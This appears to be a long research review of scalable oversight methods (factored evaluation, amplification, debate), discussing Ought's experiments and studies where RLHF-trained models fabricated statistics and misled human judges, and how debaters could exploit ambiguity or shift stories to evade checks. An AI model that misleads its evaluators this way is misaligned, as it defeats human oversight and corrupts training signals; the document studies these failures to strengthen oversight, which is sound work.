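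Another false claim was that the reviewer of a film banned in China was glad its political statement had reached a global audience despite the ban. The smaller claims supporting it were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was excited about the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the smaller claims shows any pleasure at the spread of its politics. Together, though, the smaller claims seem to prove the false one, and the judges missed the gap. The opposing expert could see it but had no way to point it out, because the review has no sentence about what the reviewer was not glad about.

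In eight of the nine false positives, judges overlooked missing evidence of this kind. Like the honest debater who couldn't reveal a dark pixel, the opposing experts had to refute a claim by showing that something was absent, under rules that let them show only what was present. Much of the error therefore came from the experiment's rules. Ought proposes changing them to let opponents write rebuttals in their own words, supported by quotations that others can attack in turn.

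Some later evidence suggests that this would work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes people checking whether AI agents had completed tasks on websites, first on their own and then with an AI checker's reasoning. The reasoning mostly helped them find failures they had missed. One person had accepted an agent's list of services and realised only after reading the checker's comments that none of the services appeared in the screenshots. However, people who change their minds after reading an AI system's reasoning may just be deferring to it. A rebuttal in words also gives a malicious expert a new way to mislead, so a judge needs some way to check the rebuttal too.

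Complicated steps played a part in eight of the nine false positives as well. Ought suggests training judges better and making the steps simpler, and simpler steps need larger trees. Splitting the question would probably have helped with the activists. If a judge had asked how old they were, the remark about the college graduate would have been a direct answer instead of one clue among many.

The false negatives matter just as much for the incentive, although Ought was more concerned about accepting false claims. In half of the 12 false negatives, the evidence was indirect. One review conveyed its approval of a film through a long paragraph about the rude and hostile people the heroine has to put up with, and no single sentence said that the film was good. An honest expert who reports the approval has nothing short to quote, so a rival who finds one sharp phrase suggesting the opposite may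 get a larger reward. Experts trained this way could learn to prefer answers that are easy to support with quotes over answers that are true. Ought expected larger trees to help here too, since they leave room to discuss what a whole paragraph conveys.

Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments also contributed to eight of the 12 false negatives, and Ought recommended checking their work more. It had not tried any of these remedies when it published the results. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, later commented on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, a short summary of the work. He found the experiments not very conclusive and asked what had happened to the follow-up, since he could find no later report.

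### Evidence that cannot be faked

Ought's judges could rely on quotations because false ones were banned, and the argument needs similarly reliable evidence in every tree. Irving and colleagues say that revealed evidence must not be a lie, and give the example of a coin toss. Two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether the coin landed heads if the judge never sees it. In the surgery example, the judge can rely on the clinic's price list and the table of trial results. There is no such record for a question about what a patient privately felt.

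The example of the high-school activists shows the limits of the rule, because the expert misled the judges with genuine quotations. *Can You Judge without Doing?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, distinguishes work whose quality is fully visible in the finished product from work whose quality depends partly on a process the product doesn't reveal. A person can learn to judge the first kind without being able to produce it. A quotation is the second kind, even though the judge can read every word of it, because its value as evidence depends on what the expert left out. The paper recommends documenting the process for such work, and the equivalent here would be to show the judge the text around each quotation. Ought notes that in some cases 300 characters instead of 200 would have been enough. A slightly longer quotation would not be enough where the relevant context runs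 through the whole review.

How much could a malicious expert achieve with true statements alone? In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people and language models tried to persuade others to choose particular answers, some of them wrong. The persuaders were free to lie. Language models made false statements in 51 per cent of their conversations and people in 49 per cent. True but misleading statements were less common, at 37 and 25 per cent. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones.

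A rule against falsehoods might not remove most of the danger from persuaders. Persuaders who are allowed to lie have little reason to be careful, so they may use falsehoods without depending on them. If a rule stopped them from lying, they could still mislead with true statements, which are harder for a judge to recognise. People and language models who labelled the conversations agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category.

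### What judges already believe

A judge can also make mistakes when all the evidence is available. Psychologists call it *belief bias* when people assess an argument by whether its conclusion fits their existing beliefs instead of whether the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues worry that if an expert opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, no reply may be able to change the judge's mind. Judges who share a culture and an education also share many beliefs, which makes these errors systematic.

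They suggest several remedies. A group could vote, although this helps only if the members' biases differ. Judges who are less prone to the bias could count for more, and psychologists have had some success in predicting who they are from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Instructions also matter, since people score higher on science tests when asked what is known rather than what they believe. Judges may improve with teaching and practice. If all this fails, it may be enough to know which questions people judge badly and not rely on those answers. Meanwhile, skilled experts would look for ways to influence the judge's biases, which helps the judge reach the truth only if a bias is easier to reduce than to strengthen.

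Small questions can reduce belief bias, an advantage that Irving and colleagues' list leaves out. Even people with firm views on whether a famous policy worked rarely have any on which of two numbers appears in the third row of a table. Breaking up a question can let the judge answer without considering the conclusion that would have triggered the bias. The judges in Ought's film experiment had no strong opinions beforehand, as the results at depth 0 confirmed, so belief bias probably explains little of what went wrong there.

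Experiments with AI advice have measured a related bias, in which people favour an answer because they expect its source to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question a language model, GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. They were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent of the time after talking to the model. The model's own first answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so people would have done better by accepting them.

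Half of the participants first read arguments that a model had written for both answers. They moved less readily towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong, though not more accurate overall. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people check a model's answers by searching online. This made people more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Factored evaluation avoids some of this because the judge always sees two rival answers, with nothing to show which one the model favours. Recchia and colleagues describe conditions close to these as ideal, with a judge who has no prior opinion and doesn't know which side the model favours. Their finding about online searches is more troubling for the method, because judges are supposed to gather more information. However, their participants knew which answer the model had given.

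More judges can't make up for evidence that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read the text of 29 pairs of AI sessions and tried to tell whether the system had followed its instructions about how to work. Their majority vote failed to recognise any of the 15 cases in which it had. The study is small, and its single author deliberately made the task difficult, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. But it illustrates how a whole group can err in the same direction. If the text didn't contain what the volunteers needed, the remedy is to give judges a record of what the system did.

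### Experts who learn what judges accept

In Ought's experiments the malicious experts were people who improvised their lies, but a model in training can try millions of answers and keep whatever the judge rewards. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a second model trained on people's ratings supplies the reward. The researchers trained a small language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. People then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right, with the story available to them.

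The training barely improved the answers, but it made them more convincing. When the reward model was built for the task, people accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers after training, up from 41 per cent before. Their overall error rate rose from 43 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The trained model made up statistics, picked out passages that seemed to support it, and argued for wrong answers more consistently than before.

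Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious faults in the training. The reward model never received the story. The model in training received only the beginning, which in more than 85 per cent of cases didn't contain enough information to settle the question. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent. They repeated only one of the three set-ups, without the human judges, and they don't dispute that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

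The dispute is more useful for premise 1 than either result alone. A reward model that hasn't seen the story has no evidence to judge by, and the expert trained against it learned to persuade. When the story was available, the reward favoured the truth. A judge in factored evaluation is somewhere between the two, since it sees a few hundred characters that the experts have selected. Despite the faults in the training, the human measurements are still a record of what people will accept. They show that readers with the source and three minutes to use it can do worse than chance against a model that is good at persuasion, however it became so.

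*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect from a more direct cause. Training language models purely on how far they shifted a listener's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, because the reward did not depend on how they achieved the shift. Three measures reduced the problem: telling the models which strategies to use, starting from a stronger model, and changing the reward to take account of misaligned behaviour. Together, they also made the models more persuasive. A tree could apply the last measure by including questions about tactics among its smallest questions, such as whether a quoted statistic appears in the source, which a judge can look up.

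### Ambiguous terms and questions of value

Some of the smallest questions have no clearly better answer, because people read the words differently. Ought found that the main claim was not necessarily false in three of its false positives, and that the claim's truth was doubtful in five of its false negatives. The experts had been at least 90 per cent sure in every case.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) met the same difficulty with very small questions. Two people read a document, a statement and a model's reasoning about whether the document supported the statement, then judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything in it was debatable. The researchers ran a further round of checks to look for mistakes, and revised 65 annotations across 106 cases. They set aside cases as ambiguous where the two people did not clearly agree and neither had made a mistake. Careful readers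 with the whole document had often been wrong, and other cases had no settled answer. Ought's remedy for ambiguous claims is to have several people review each one before anyone builds a tree on it. A judge could also ask what a disputed word means before asking whether the statement is true. When an ambiguity remains, neither answer is better, so a reward can't encourage a correct one, but an expert may still be able to exploit the confusion in a larger question that depends on it.

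Judges can disagree on questions of value without anyone being mistaken. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support people's ability to make their own choices, had 468 paid workers rate 900 assistant replies. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was weak, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A language model agreed more closely with the workers' average, at 0.58. The researchers suspect that some of the disagreement comes from haste or lack of knowledge. Some may also come from real differences in what people want from an assistant.

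This causes trouble when a stranger has to answer one of the tree's questions of value. In the surgery example, a judge who is asked how bad a small risk to the patient's eyesight is will answer from their own feelings, and averaging many judges' answers will give the public's view rather than the patient's. The judge can instead be asked what this patient would think, given what they have said about themselves, using the patient's own words as evidence. Or the patient can weigh the reasons themselves and pass on only the factual questions, as in Ought's example.

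Not every judgement of this sort belongs to the person asking, however. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to the safety of another. This is a small part of a larger assessment, but it has no agreed test, and experts may well disagree about it. They point out that proposals such as debate and iterated amplification assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. Choosing and training judges well, or having a panel deliberate in a structured way, would help, but they doubt that this would be enough. They think breaking up a task is still worthwhile as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often this is so in safety research. Premise 1 requires more than that, because most judges could still get a part wrong even if it is easier than the whole.

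## Whether hard questions break into smaller ones

Even judges who never misread a quotation need to be shown the right quotations. Premise 2 is that each harder question has sub-questions whose true answers let its judge pick the better answer more often than not. People defend and attack two forms of this premise, which are easy to confuse.

The weak form is that people can split the choice between two finished answers into smaller questions. The strong form is that they can split all of the work this way, including finding the answer. Ought began with the strong form, which it called factored cognition. Its *Progress update* (July 2018) describes splitting the thinking behind a difficult question into small pieces for "individual agents who don't know the big picture".

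Factored evaluation needs only the weak form, because the experts can produce whole answers by any means. If an expert says that 8,051 is 83 × 97, the judge can check this with one multiplication, without knowing how the expert found the factors. For some other questions, judges can see that an answer is better only by going through the reasoning that led to it. They then have to divide that reasoning as well, which makes the weak form nearly as demanding as the strong one.

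Most of the evidence comes from groups that tried to produce answers. If a group finds the right answer, a judge can use it to choose between two rival answers, so a success supports both the strong and weak forms. A failure counts against the weak form only if the same problem would also prevent a judge from choosing correctly.

### The case for dividing

Christiano and colleagues made the main case that hard questions break into smaller ones in their 2018 paper on amplification. In their longest example, a person judges two designs for a public transit system by asking which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. To compare usefulness, the person asks which passengers each design would serve badly, how many people would travel and how often the service would break down. To forecast passenger numbers, they start from present use, correct for measurement errors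 and extend the trend. To estimate construction costs, they look up comparable projects and work out how this one differs.

Many of the smallest questions look manageable. A judge can find out what another city paid for its tram line, for example. It is harder to say how the proposed line differs, because the answer draws on much of what an expert knows. Somebody also has to weigh the results, such as by deciding how much disruption now is worth a cheaper service later. Christiano and colleagues accept that this takes value judgements and hope that the model will learn them along with the rest.

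Their more general argument is that organisations often do much better than individuals. They expect copies of a model to be easier to organise than people, because the copies are trained only to solve the problem they receive, so nobody has to manage their politics or conflicting preferences. The copies can also work one after another when a job can't be done in parallel. Even very inefficient collaboration can be useful. If ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one, the model can still learn from them, but a gain that small may not be enough for a judge in factored evaluation.

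The comparison with organisations also has a weakness, as Goldhaber and Evans (2020) point out in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. In most real teams, everyone knows what the task is. Factored cognition instead calls for pieces that make sense on their own, so that someone could solve part of a physics problem without having seen the problem or knowing that it is about physics. The success of companies is therefore better evidence that work can be divided among people who share the background than among people who don't.

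### Documents too long for any judge

A judge can sometimes break down a question about material they haven't read. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document. Answering requires understanding the whole document, but choosing sub-questions may not. The judge looks at small parts when necessary and asks questions that depend on less and less of the text, until each depends on a single fact. In the amplification experiments, the model that learned to choose the sub-questions never saw the whole context.

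Breaking a question into smaller ones can fail when facts matter only in combination. Suppose page 12 of a 100-page document specifies ordinary steel bolts and page 87 says that the structure will stand in seawater. Neither page is alarming by itself, so a hundred judges who read one page each will report no problem. Checking every pair of pages would take 4,950 judgements, and every set of three would take 161,700.

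Factored evaluation handles this better than factored generation does, because the experts have read everything. An expert who has noticed the problem can name the two pages, and one judge can read both. The judge doesn't have to hold all the facts together if the expert can and only a few facts decide the question. When many facts each contribute a little, the expert can't narrow them down to a few for the judge to read. This happened in Ought's film experiment, where the high-school activists' ages were clear only from remarks spread across the whole review.

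### A person consulting copies of themselves

To picture how much people could achieve by dividing questions if they had unlimited help, Christiano imagines a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano calls this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", and it takes the strong form of the premise to its limit.

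*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, explains why HCH might be very capable. One copy of Hugh can think about a problem for a while, write down how far he got and ask another copy to continue. A long enough chain of copies does the work of one person thinking for years. Chains can combine into teams and teams into companies, until HCH could match the mental work of an economy the size of the United States'. Even a hard mathematical problem can be divided to some extent. One copy lists possible approaches and others try them. Listing approaches can itself be divided into looking at features of the problem and asking whether anything similar has come up before.

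Zhu also argues that every difficult insight comes from a chain of easier ones. He supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 points makes progress a hundred times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need two billion years. Both the 2,000 years and the hundredfold slowdown are guesses. The example also concerns one person with one memory, whereas each copy of Hugh starts with only what another copy wrote down for him.

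Knowledge that takes years to acquire is a particular difficulty. If Hugh doesn't know calculus, it is hard to see how copies of him could design a rocket by passing questions down a tree. Christiano later extended HCH to let the copies talk to each other directly and share a written memory. Zhu suggests that the knowledge would build up in that memory as people work on it like ants in a colony, though he says he is still somewhat confused about the details.

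### Understanding that no member has

The comparison with ants resembles an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, raised against amplification. He imagined copies of an agent that each run for a single day. Each starts out knowing only arithmetic and is bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that depends on advanced calculus. He could imagine them doing it only by following rules, and so running a larger program that none of them understood.

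If that is how they do it, their good intentions don't protect anyone. Yudkowsky compared them to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who follows written rules to produce replies in a language he can't read. The man might be kind and honest, but he has no influence over what the replies mean.

Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts don't guarantee a well-meaning whole. He hoped to combine them in ways that added ability without adding a search for harmful results. He also expected that people who each had only a short time would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether people can divide thinking at all, and proposed finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and trying them.

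Factored evaluation avoids part of this objection because the judges don't have to invent anything. If two experts propose rival ways of training a network, a judge can compare how many mistakes each one made on the same test. But the test doesn't settle whether the better method will stay reliable on much larger networks, and the judge may not understand either expert's argument about that. An expert can explain each unfamiliar term using simpler ones, but a judge who starts from algebra may have to learn more terms than they can in a day to follow the argument.

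The judge could instead apply a rule without understanding it. Rewards might still favour true answers to the question as written, but no judge could tell whether the question still meant what the person asking it intended.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

In late 2018, Ought tried out the step that HCH depends on, in which one person makes some progress and leaves notes for the next. Ought's *Progress update* (December 2018) says the aim was to see how people would divide problems when the software didn't force them to use questions and answers. Goldhaber and Evans later published the results.

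The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. The players, 103 volunteer programmers, took turns of ten minutes in a shared document and a code editor, each handing over to someone who had not seen the problem before. In 48 hours of work, they started 40 problems and solved four.

A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for one of these problems. Relay players together spent an average of 72 minutes on each, though the time was spread unevenly and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans conclude that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone. They are uncertain because they made no rigorous comparison and because players might have learned to divide the work better with practice.

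One player described opening a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, reading such a document took the whole ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which took about ten minutes and didn't require understanding the full problem. Notes can also do harm. Goldhaber and Evans mention an experiment on how people pass on strategies for using a tool. According to the discussion of their article, passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon.

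The longest chain had 41 people and lasted almost seven hours. They failed partly because one line of code wrongly marked the first digit of a number as unused, a mistake nobody found in ten minutes.

This is evidence against the strong form of the premise, at least for untrained people with very short turns, but it counts much less against the weak form. Suppose one expert defends the faulty program and another points to a line as wrong. A judge who looks only at that line and a description of what it should do could probably decide within ten minutes. The 41 players had to search for the mistake themselves, whereas in factored evaluation the experts do the searching.

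The result also didn't completely surprise people who were hopeful about dividing questions. Before anyone had played, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah predicted that ten minutes would be far too short for one of the harder problems, because explaining things to another person takes so long. He later said he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

### Companies, contracts and a disappointing app

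John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks Ought could have predicted the failure from ordinary working life. In his view, anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows that humans are bad at dividing intellectual work. He argues that large bureaucracies perform badly, even though most of their staff mean well, because coordination is scarce. He accepts that some problems divide easily, as assembly lines show. But a plan that relies on dividing everything can fail if nobody knows how to divide one part.

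An engineer who broadly agreed with him described how this happens. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only if they constantly explain things to each other and end up understanding much of the same material. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, which someone who sees only the laser won't find. A problem with a chip may disappear when someone realises that the customer wanted something slightly different.

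Wei Dai replied that economists attribute the inefficiency of organisations mainly to their members' different interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Shah pointed out that identical copies could all learn one elaborate way of working together, while a company has to teach each employee separately. Wentworth found this more convincing, but said that if so much depended on it, testing it on people should be a high priority.

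Judges in factored evaluation have less to coordinate, because they don't have to build one product out of many people's work. Wentworth's second objection applies to them more directly. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023), he argued that people usually get poor results when they pay for thinking they couldn't have done themselves. For example, his uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write an app to track customers and got a mess.

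Jonathan Paulson objected that this would rule out most white-collar work. No individual could design an iPhone or an airliner, yet people buy working ones, often because becoming confident that a job was done right is easier than doing it. Wentworth replied that successful cases usually happen instead because the buyer could have done any single part of the work, the real aim was to impress people who know no better, or the product is so standardised that experts notice one another's mistakes. Patients are easy to fool with placebos, for instance, but other doctors have at least some idea of what should work.

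Another participant, DirectedEvolution, suggested a rule almost the same as premise 2. A non-expert can delegate any achievable task if they can divide it into parts, check whether each part succeeded, and offer a reward for each. President Kennedy didn't need to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon and come back. Louis XV of France could have offered a fortune for a smallpox vaccine, but his contemporaries had no standard way to test whether a medicine worked.

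DirectedEvolution added that experts might also help work out how to check an answer, since a layperson can sometimes check a proposed test. Wentworth compared this to a client who knows nothing about lines and colours and hires one expert after another to advise her on how to judge the last one. He thought she would do better to pick up a pencil and draw some lines. His reply is also a serious objection to a judge always asking the experts what procedure to follow. Asking helps only if the judge can tell a good procedure from a bad one, and sometimes that takes the same knowledge as answering the original question.

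The uncle's app shows where rival experts could help. Simon Fischer pointed out that nobody needs to write code to notice that an app is slow and full of bugs. Wentworth agreed, but said that his uncle would have needed to know about code to pick a competent developer. Factored evaluation would have let the uncle compare two finished apps instead of two developers. He could then have chosen the faster one, and a rival developer would have had a reason to show him a fault he couldn't see, such as a way for strangers to read his customers' addresses. The method would not have helped with a fault he couldn't recognise even when shown it.

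### Dividing a sum to produce it or to judge it

A small experiment with a language model makes the difference between producing and judging easier to measure. In *Factored Cognition*, the research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, arithmetic problems with nested brackets. The model either answered directly or worked out the answer in several steps.

| Depth of nesting | Correct in steps | Correct directly |
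|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 17% | 1.6% |

Breaking problems into smaller questions helped at every depth, and by a larger factor on the harder problems. The model was still wrong most of the time at depth 3, because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. GPT-3 is a very old model, so the exact percentages matter less than the larger gain on harder problems.

Getting 17 per cent of answers right might be enough to help a judge choose between a true answer and a false one, though it is too few for someone who needs the answers themselves. Suppose the judge is no better than GPT-3, works the problem out in steps, picks the answer that matches the result and tosses a coin if neither does. If the judge's mistakes never match the false answer, the true one wins about 59 per cent of the time, a margin of 0.17. Its lead then equals one standard deviation of chance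 variation after about 33 comparisons. With the direct method, the true answer wins 50.8 per cent of the time, and reaching that point takes about 3,900 comparisons.

A judge of this kind only has to reach the true answer more often than any particular false one, whereas a group that produces answers has to be right most of the time to be much use. But if the judge forgets the same minus sign in 20 per cent of attempts and reaches the true answer less often than that, the answer without the minus sign wins.

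### A proof, a novel and a research plan

Long proofs suit the weak form of the premise. Suppose one expert says a 300-step proof is correct and another says it isn't. The judge asks the second expert which step fails, then checks whether that step follows from the earlier ones it relies on. If the step is too large to check, the judge can ask the first expert to break it into smaller ones. One false step is enough to reject the proof, so the judge doesn't have to check the other 299. Finding the proof might have taken an idea that couldn't be divided into smaller tasks, but the judge can check the disputed step without having come up with that idea.

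A judge who evaluates a proof by checking its steps learns that the theorem holds without learning why. That is often acceptable. A more serious problem arises if the theorem doesn't mean what the person asking thinks it means. For example, every step in a proof that a system is secure can be valid even if the proof's definition of "secure" leaves out stolen passwords. Checking the steps won't show whether the definition fits what the person wanted to know.

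Much more is lost when a question about literary tone is broken into smaller ones. One example is whether the narrator of Jane Austen's *Emma* is fond of her heroine or ridiculing her. The judge might ask where the narrator corrects Emma, where she takes Emma's side and which words sound mocking. Both experts could answer with dozens of genuine quotations. Austen also often reports Emma's mistaken beliefs as if they were facts, so a judge who sees one such sentence alone will probably misread it, and other judges will misread it in the same way. An expert can correct the misreading by adding the later passage in which Emma turns out to be wrong. But no short list of passages conveys how hundreds of these sentences affect someone who reads them in order.

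Zhu's account of Christiano's views allows for limits of this sort. When people can name the features they notice in a picture, they can ask about each one separately. For tasks such as translation, where people can't explain most of what they know, Christiano suggested that they may eventually have to rely on just observing that two things commonly occur together. For *Emma*, a judge could ask how most people who finished the novel described its tone. Someone can look up the answer or run a survey to find it, so honest answers can be rewarded. But the question is about readers, and somebody who thinks most of them missed the point will not accept it as a substitute.

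Choosing a research strategy falls between the two. Suppose a cancer laboratory has to decide whether to spend the next five years on vaccines or drugs. A judge can ask what similar programmes achieved, what each plan assumes, what it would cost and how soon the researchers would know it had failed. The first two questions have checkable parts. But judging each consideration separately can hide how they affect each other, as with the laser and the algorithm. For instance, equipment for the vaccine work might make a third line of research possible, but a comparison of costs would count it only as an expense.

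An expert who sees such a connection can point it out, and a rival has a reason to do so if the reward depends on it. Some of what experienced researchers know is harder to put into words, such as a sense that a field is nearly exhausted. Without that knowledge, a judge given true answers to all the sub-questions might pick the better plan 55 per cent of the time or 45 per cent, and only the first gives a good incentive. One way to find out is to give judges pairs of old proposals and hide the outcomes. Luck would still blur the result, since the better plan doesn't always have the better outcome.

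## What each expert is rewarded for

Good sub-questions help little if experts gain by answering them falsely. Premise 3 rules this out by assuming that each expert gives the answer that earns it the most on its own question and ignores the effect on the rest of the tree. Whether experts would do this depends partly on how they are rewarded.

In factored evaluation, each question has its own experts, who earn a reward for that question only. In iterated amplification, as Christiano and colleagues proposed it in 2018, a model learns without rewards, by copying the answers of a person who has the model's help. In debate, the same two players argue from start to finish, and the judge rewards one of them at the end.

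### A small tree with a false price

Suppose the question is whether laser eye surgery costs less than glasses over ten years. The judge asks what the clinic charges and what ten years of glasses cost. The true figures are £4,000 for surgery and £3,000 for glasses, so surgery costs more. The expert whose answer wins gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0.

Now suppose the judge asks one of these two experts for the clinic's price, uses the reply straight away, and checks it against the price list only one time in ten. An expert that says surgery costs less and gives the price as £2,500 wins whenever the judge doesn't check, so its expected reward is 0.9. If both experts answer both questions truthfully, each wins half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5, so the expert does better by lying about the price.

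A second reward for the price alone may not be enough to prevent this. If the expert also earns 1 for the price unless a check shows it is false, lying reduces that reward by 0.1 on average but still gains the expert 0.4 on the larger question.

Factored evaluation removes that gain by giving the price question to a different expert. This expert earns the same amount whichever answer wins the surgery question, so it would only lose the 0.1 by giving a false price. It therefore reports £4,000, and an expert who says surgery costs less will lose.

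### Copying an answer instead of earning a reward

In iterated amplification by imitation, the model also gains nothing by giving a false price. Training moves its answer closer to the one that the assisted person gave. If that person read the price list and wrote £4,000, training makes £4,000 more likely, regardless of which answer to the surgery question wins. Christiano and colleagues regard this independence from the main question as the largest conceptual difference from debate, where the system that answers a sub-question has been trained to defend a particular answer to the main question.

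But imitation doesn't distinguish serious mistakes from trivial ones. The model in their experiments learned to predict answers symbol by symbol. With this training, a model that splits its probability evenly between £4,000 and £4,001 gets the same score as one that splits it evenly between £4,000 and £1,000, even though only the second mistake would make surgery look cheaper than glasses. A judge comparing £4,001 with £1,000 could easily choose the better answer.

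*Paul's research agenda FAQ* raises a related worry, that copying might lose many small details, which could matter a great deal after a hundred rounds. It answers that imitation mainly gets each new agent started, and that most of the assurance comes from a further stage of training with rewards. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that many important applications would use the assisted person's answers to learn a reward function, then train the model to maximise it. The designers would then have to decide again how to reward each answer.

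### How debate checks a tree by opening one path

A debater who gives the clinic's price does have a stake in the question about surgery. But the game is zero-sum, meaning the rival's reward rises by exactly as much as the liar's falls, so the rival has a reason to expose a lie. If the liar gives the price as £2,500, the rival can dispute it and send the judge to the price list, and so win instead of losing. Because the check is no longer random, the liar's expected reward drops from 0.9 to 0. Even if the judge misreads price lists 20 per cent of the time, the liar's expected reward is only 0.2, less than the 0.5 from telling the truth.

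The liar might try to avoid being caught by changing its story. If the rival disputes the clinic's price, the liar could admit that it is £4,000 and claim that ten years of glasses cost £5,000. If the rival disputes the cost of glasses instead, the liar could give the true £3,000 and claim that the clinic charges £2,500. The judge looks only at the disputed figure, which is true in both cases.

A commitment rule prevents this by making the player state both figures before the rival chooses which to dispute. Any pair of figures that makes surgery cheaper must include a false one, and the rival can dispute that one. The same rule makes debate work for counting the primes up to 100. A player who claims there are 26 must give a count for each half of the range before the rival picks a half, and they repeat this step until only a single number is left.

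On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes, who had run debate experiments with people at OpenAI, described one player as having a tree of claims in its head while the other moves down it looking for a flaw. A path that ends at a sound claim is evidence that the whole tree is sound if a capable opponent chose it, but very weak evidence if the opponent played badly. Barnes therefore warned against treating one transcript as proof of an answer. Debate is meant to supply a training signal, and it takes many debates to train players whose choices are informative.

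Each side accuses the other of a mistake, so a judge choosing which sub-questions to follow could only guess. Barnes's rules let the players choose instead, for a small fee. Suppose each choice costs 0.05 and winning earns 1. Getting from the false total of 26 primes down to the number 91 takes six choices, so the honest player pays 0.3 and finishes with 0.7. A liar who pays to examine true counts finds no mistake and loses the fees. Without a fee, the liar could keep moving the debate to irrelevant questions until it ended in a draw, and the method would be useless if most debates ended that way.

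Ambiguous words give players another way to change their story. In Barnes's experiments, people debated what happens to the water level when an iceberg containing an air bubble melts. A player could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice with its bubble in another. Her remedy was to question a copy of the player saved when it made the claim. That copy doesn't know which meaning will be convenient later. If it answers at random, the opponent can ask several copies and show the judge that they disagree.

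Rewarding experts separately doesn't solve this problem. Two honest experts in different branches may read the same word differently, and a judge who combines their answers may reach a false conclusion even though nobody lied. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a similar point about debates in which people judge only the last claims on each path. Factored evaluation has a judge at every level, but each judge still needs to see what each expert meant.

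The table compares the three methods, using the question about the clinic's price.

| | Factored evaluation | Amplification by imitation | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the price | An expert with no stake in the surgery question | A copy of the model | A player with a stake in the surgery question |
| What the price earns | A reward for that question alone | No reward | Nothing until the debate ends |
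| What discourages a lie | A judge may prefer a rival's price | Training favours the price the person gave | The rival gains by exposing it |
| Main weakness | Questions in the middle may be hard to judge | Serious and trivial mistakes can count equally | A player may defend its earlier lies |

### What the PSPACE theorem assumes

In theory, a single path can be enough for very hard problems. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. "Polynomial" means that the time or number of statements grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square.

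The proof adds one statement at a time. Let H be a program that acts as judge and q a yes-or-no question. With no debate, the answer is whatever H says about q. If a first player who wants H to say yes can add a statement x, the answer is yes when some x persuades H. Now let a second player who wants a no reply with y. The first player wins only if it has a statement that survives every possible reply:

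∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = yes

The symbol ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every". Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀. Computer scientists already knew that any PSPACE problem can be written as such a formula, with polynomially many alternations. The answer to the problem is yes exactly when the first player has a winning strategy, so the outcome of perfect play gives the answer.

Here "optimal play" means that the players find the best statement, however long the search takes, and that H applies its rule without error. Buhl and colleagues report that allowing questions to earlier copies of a player extends the theoretical reach to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE. That result also needs players with unlimited computing power. It remains unclear how much of this reach real players can achieve, since they may know that an argument contains a false step but be unable to find it.

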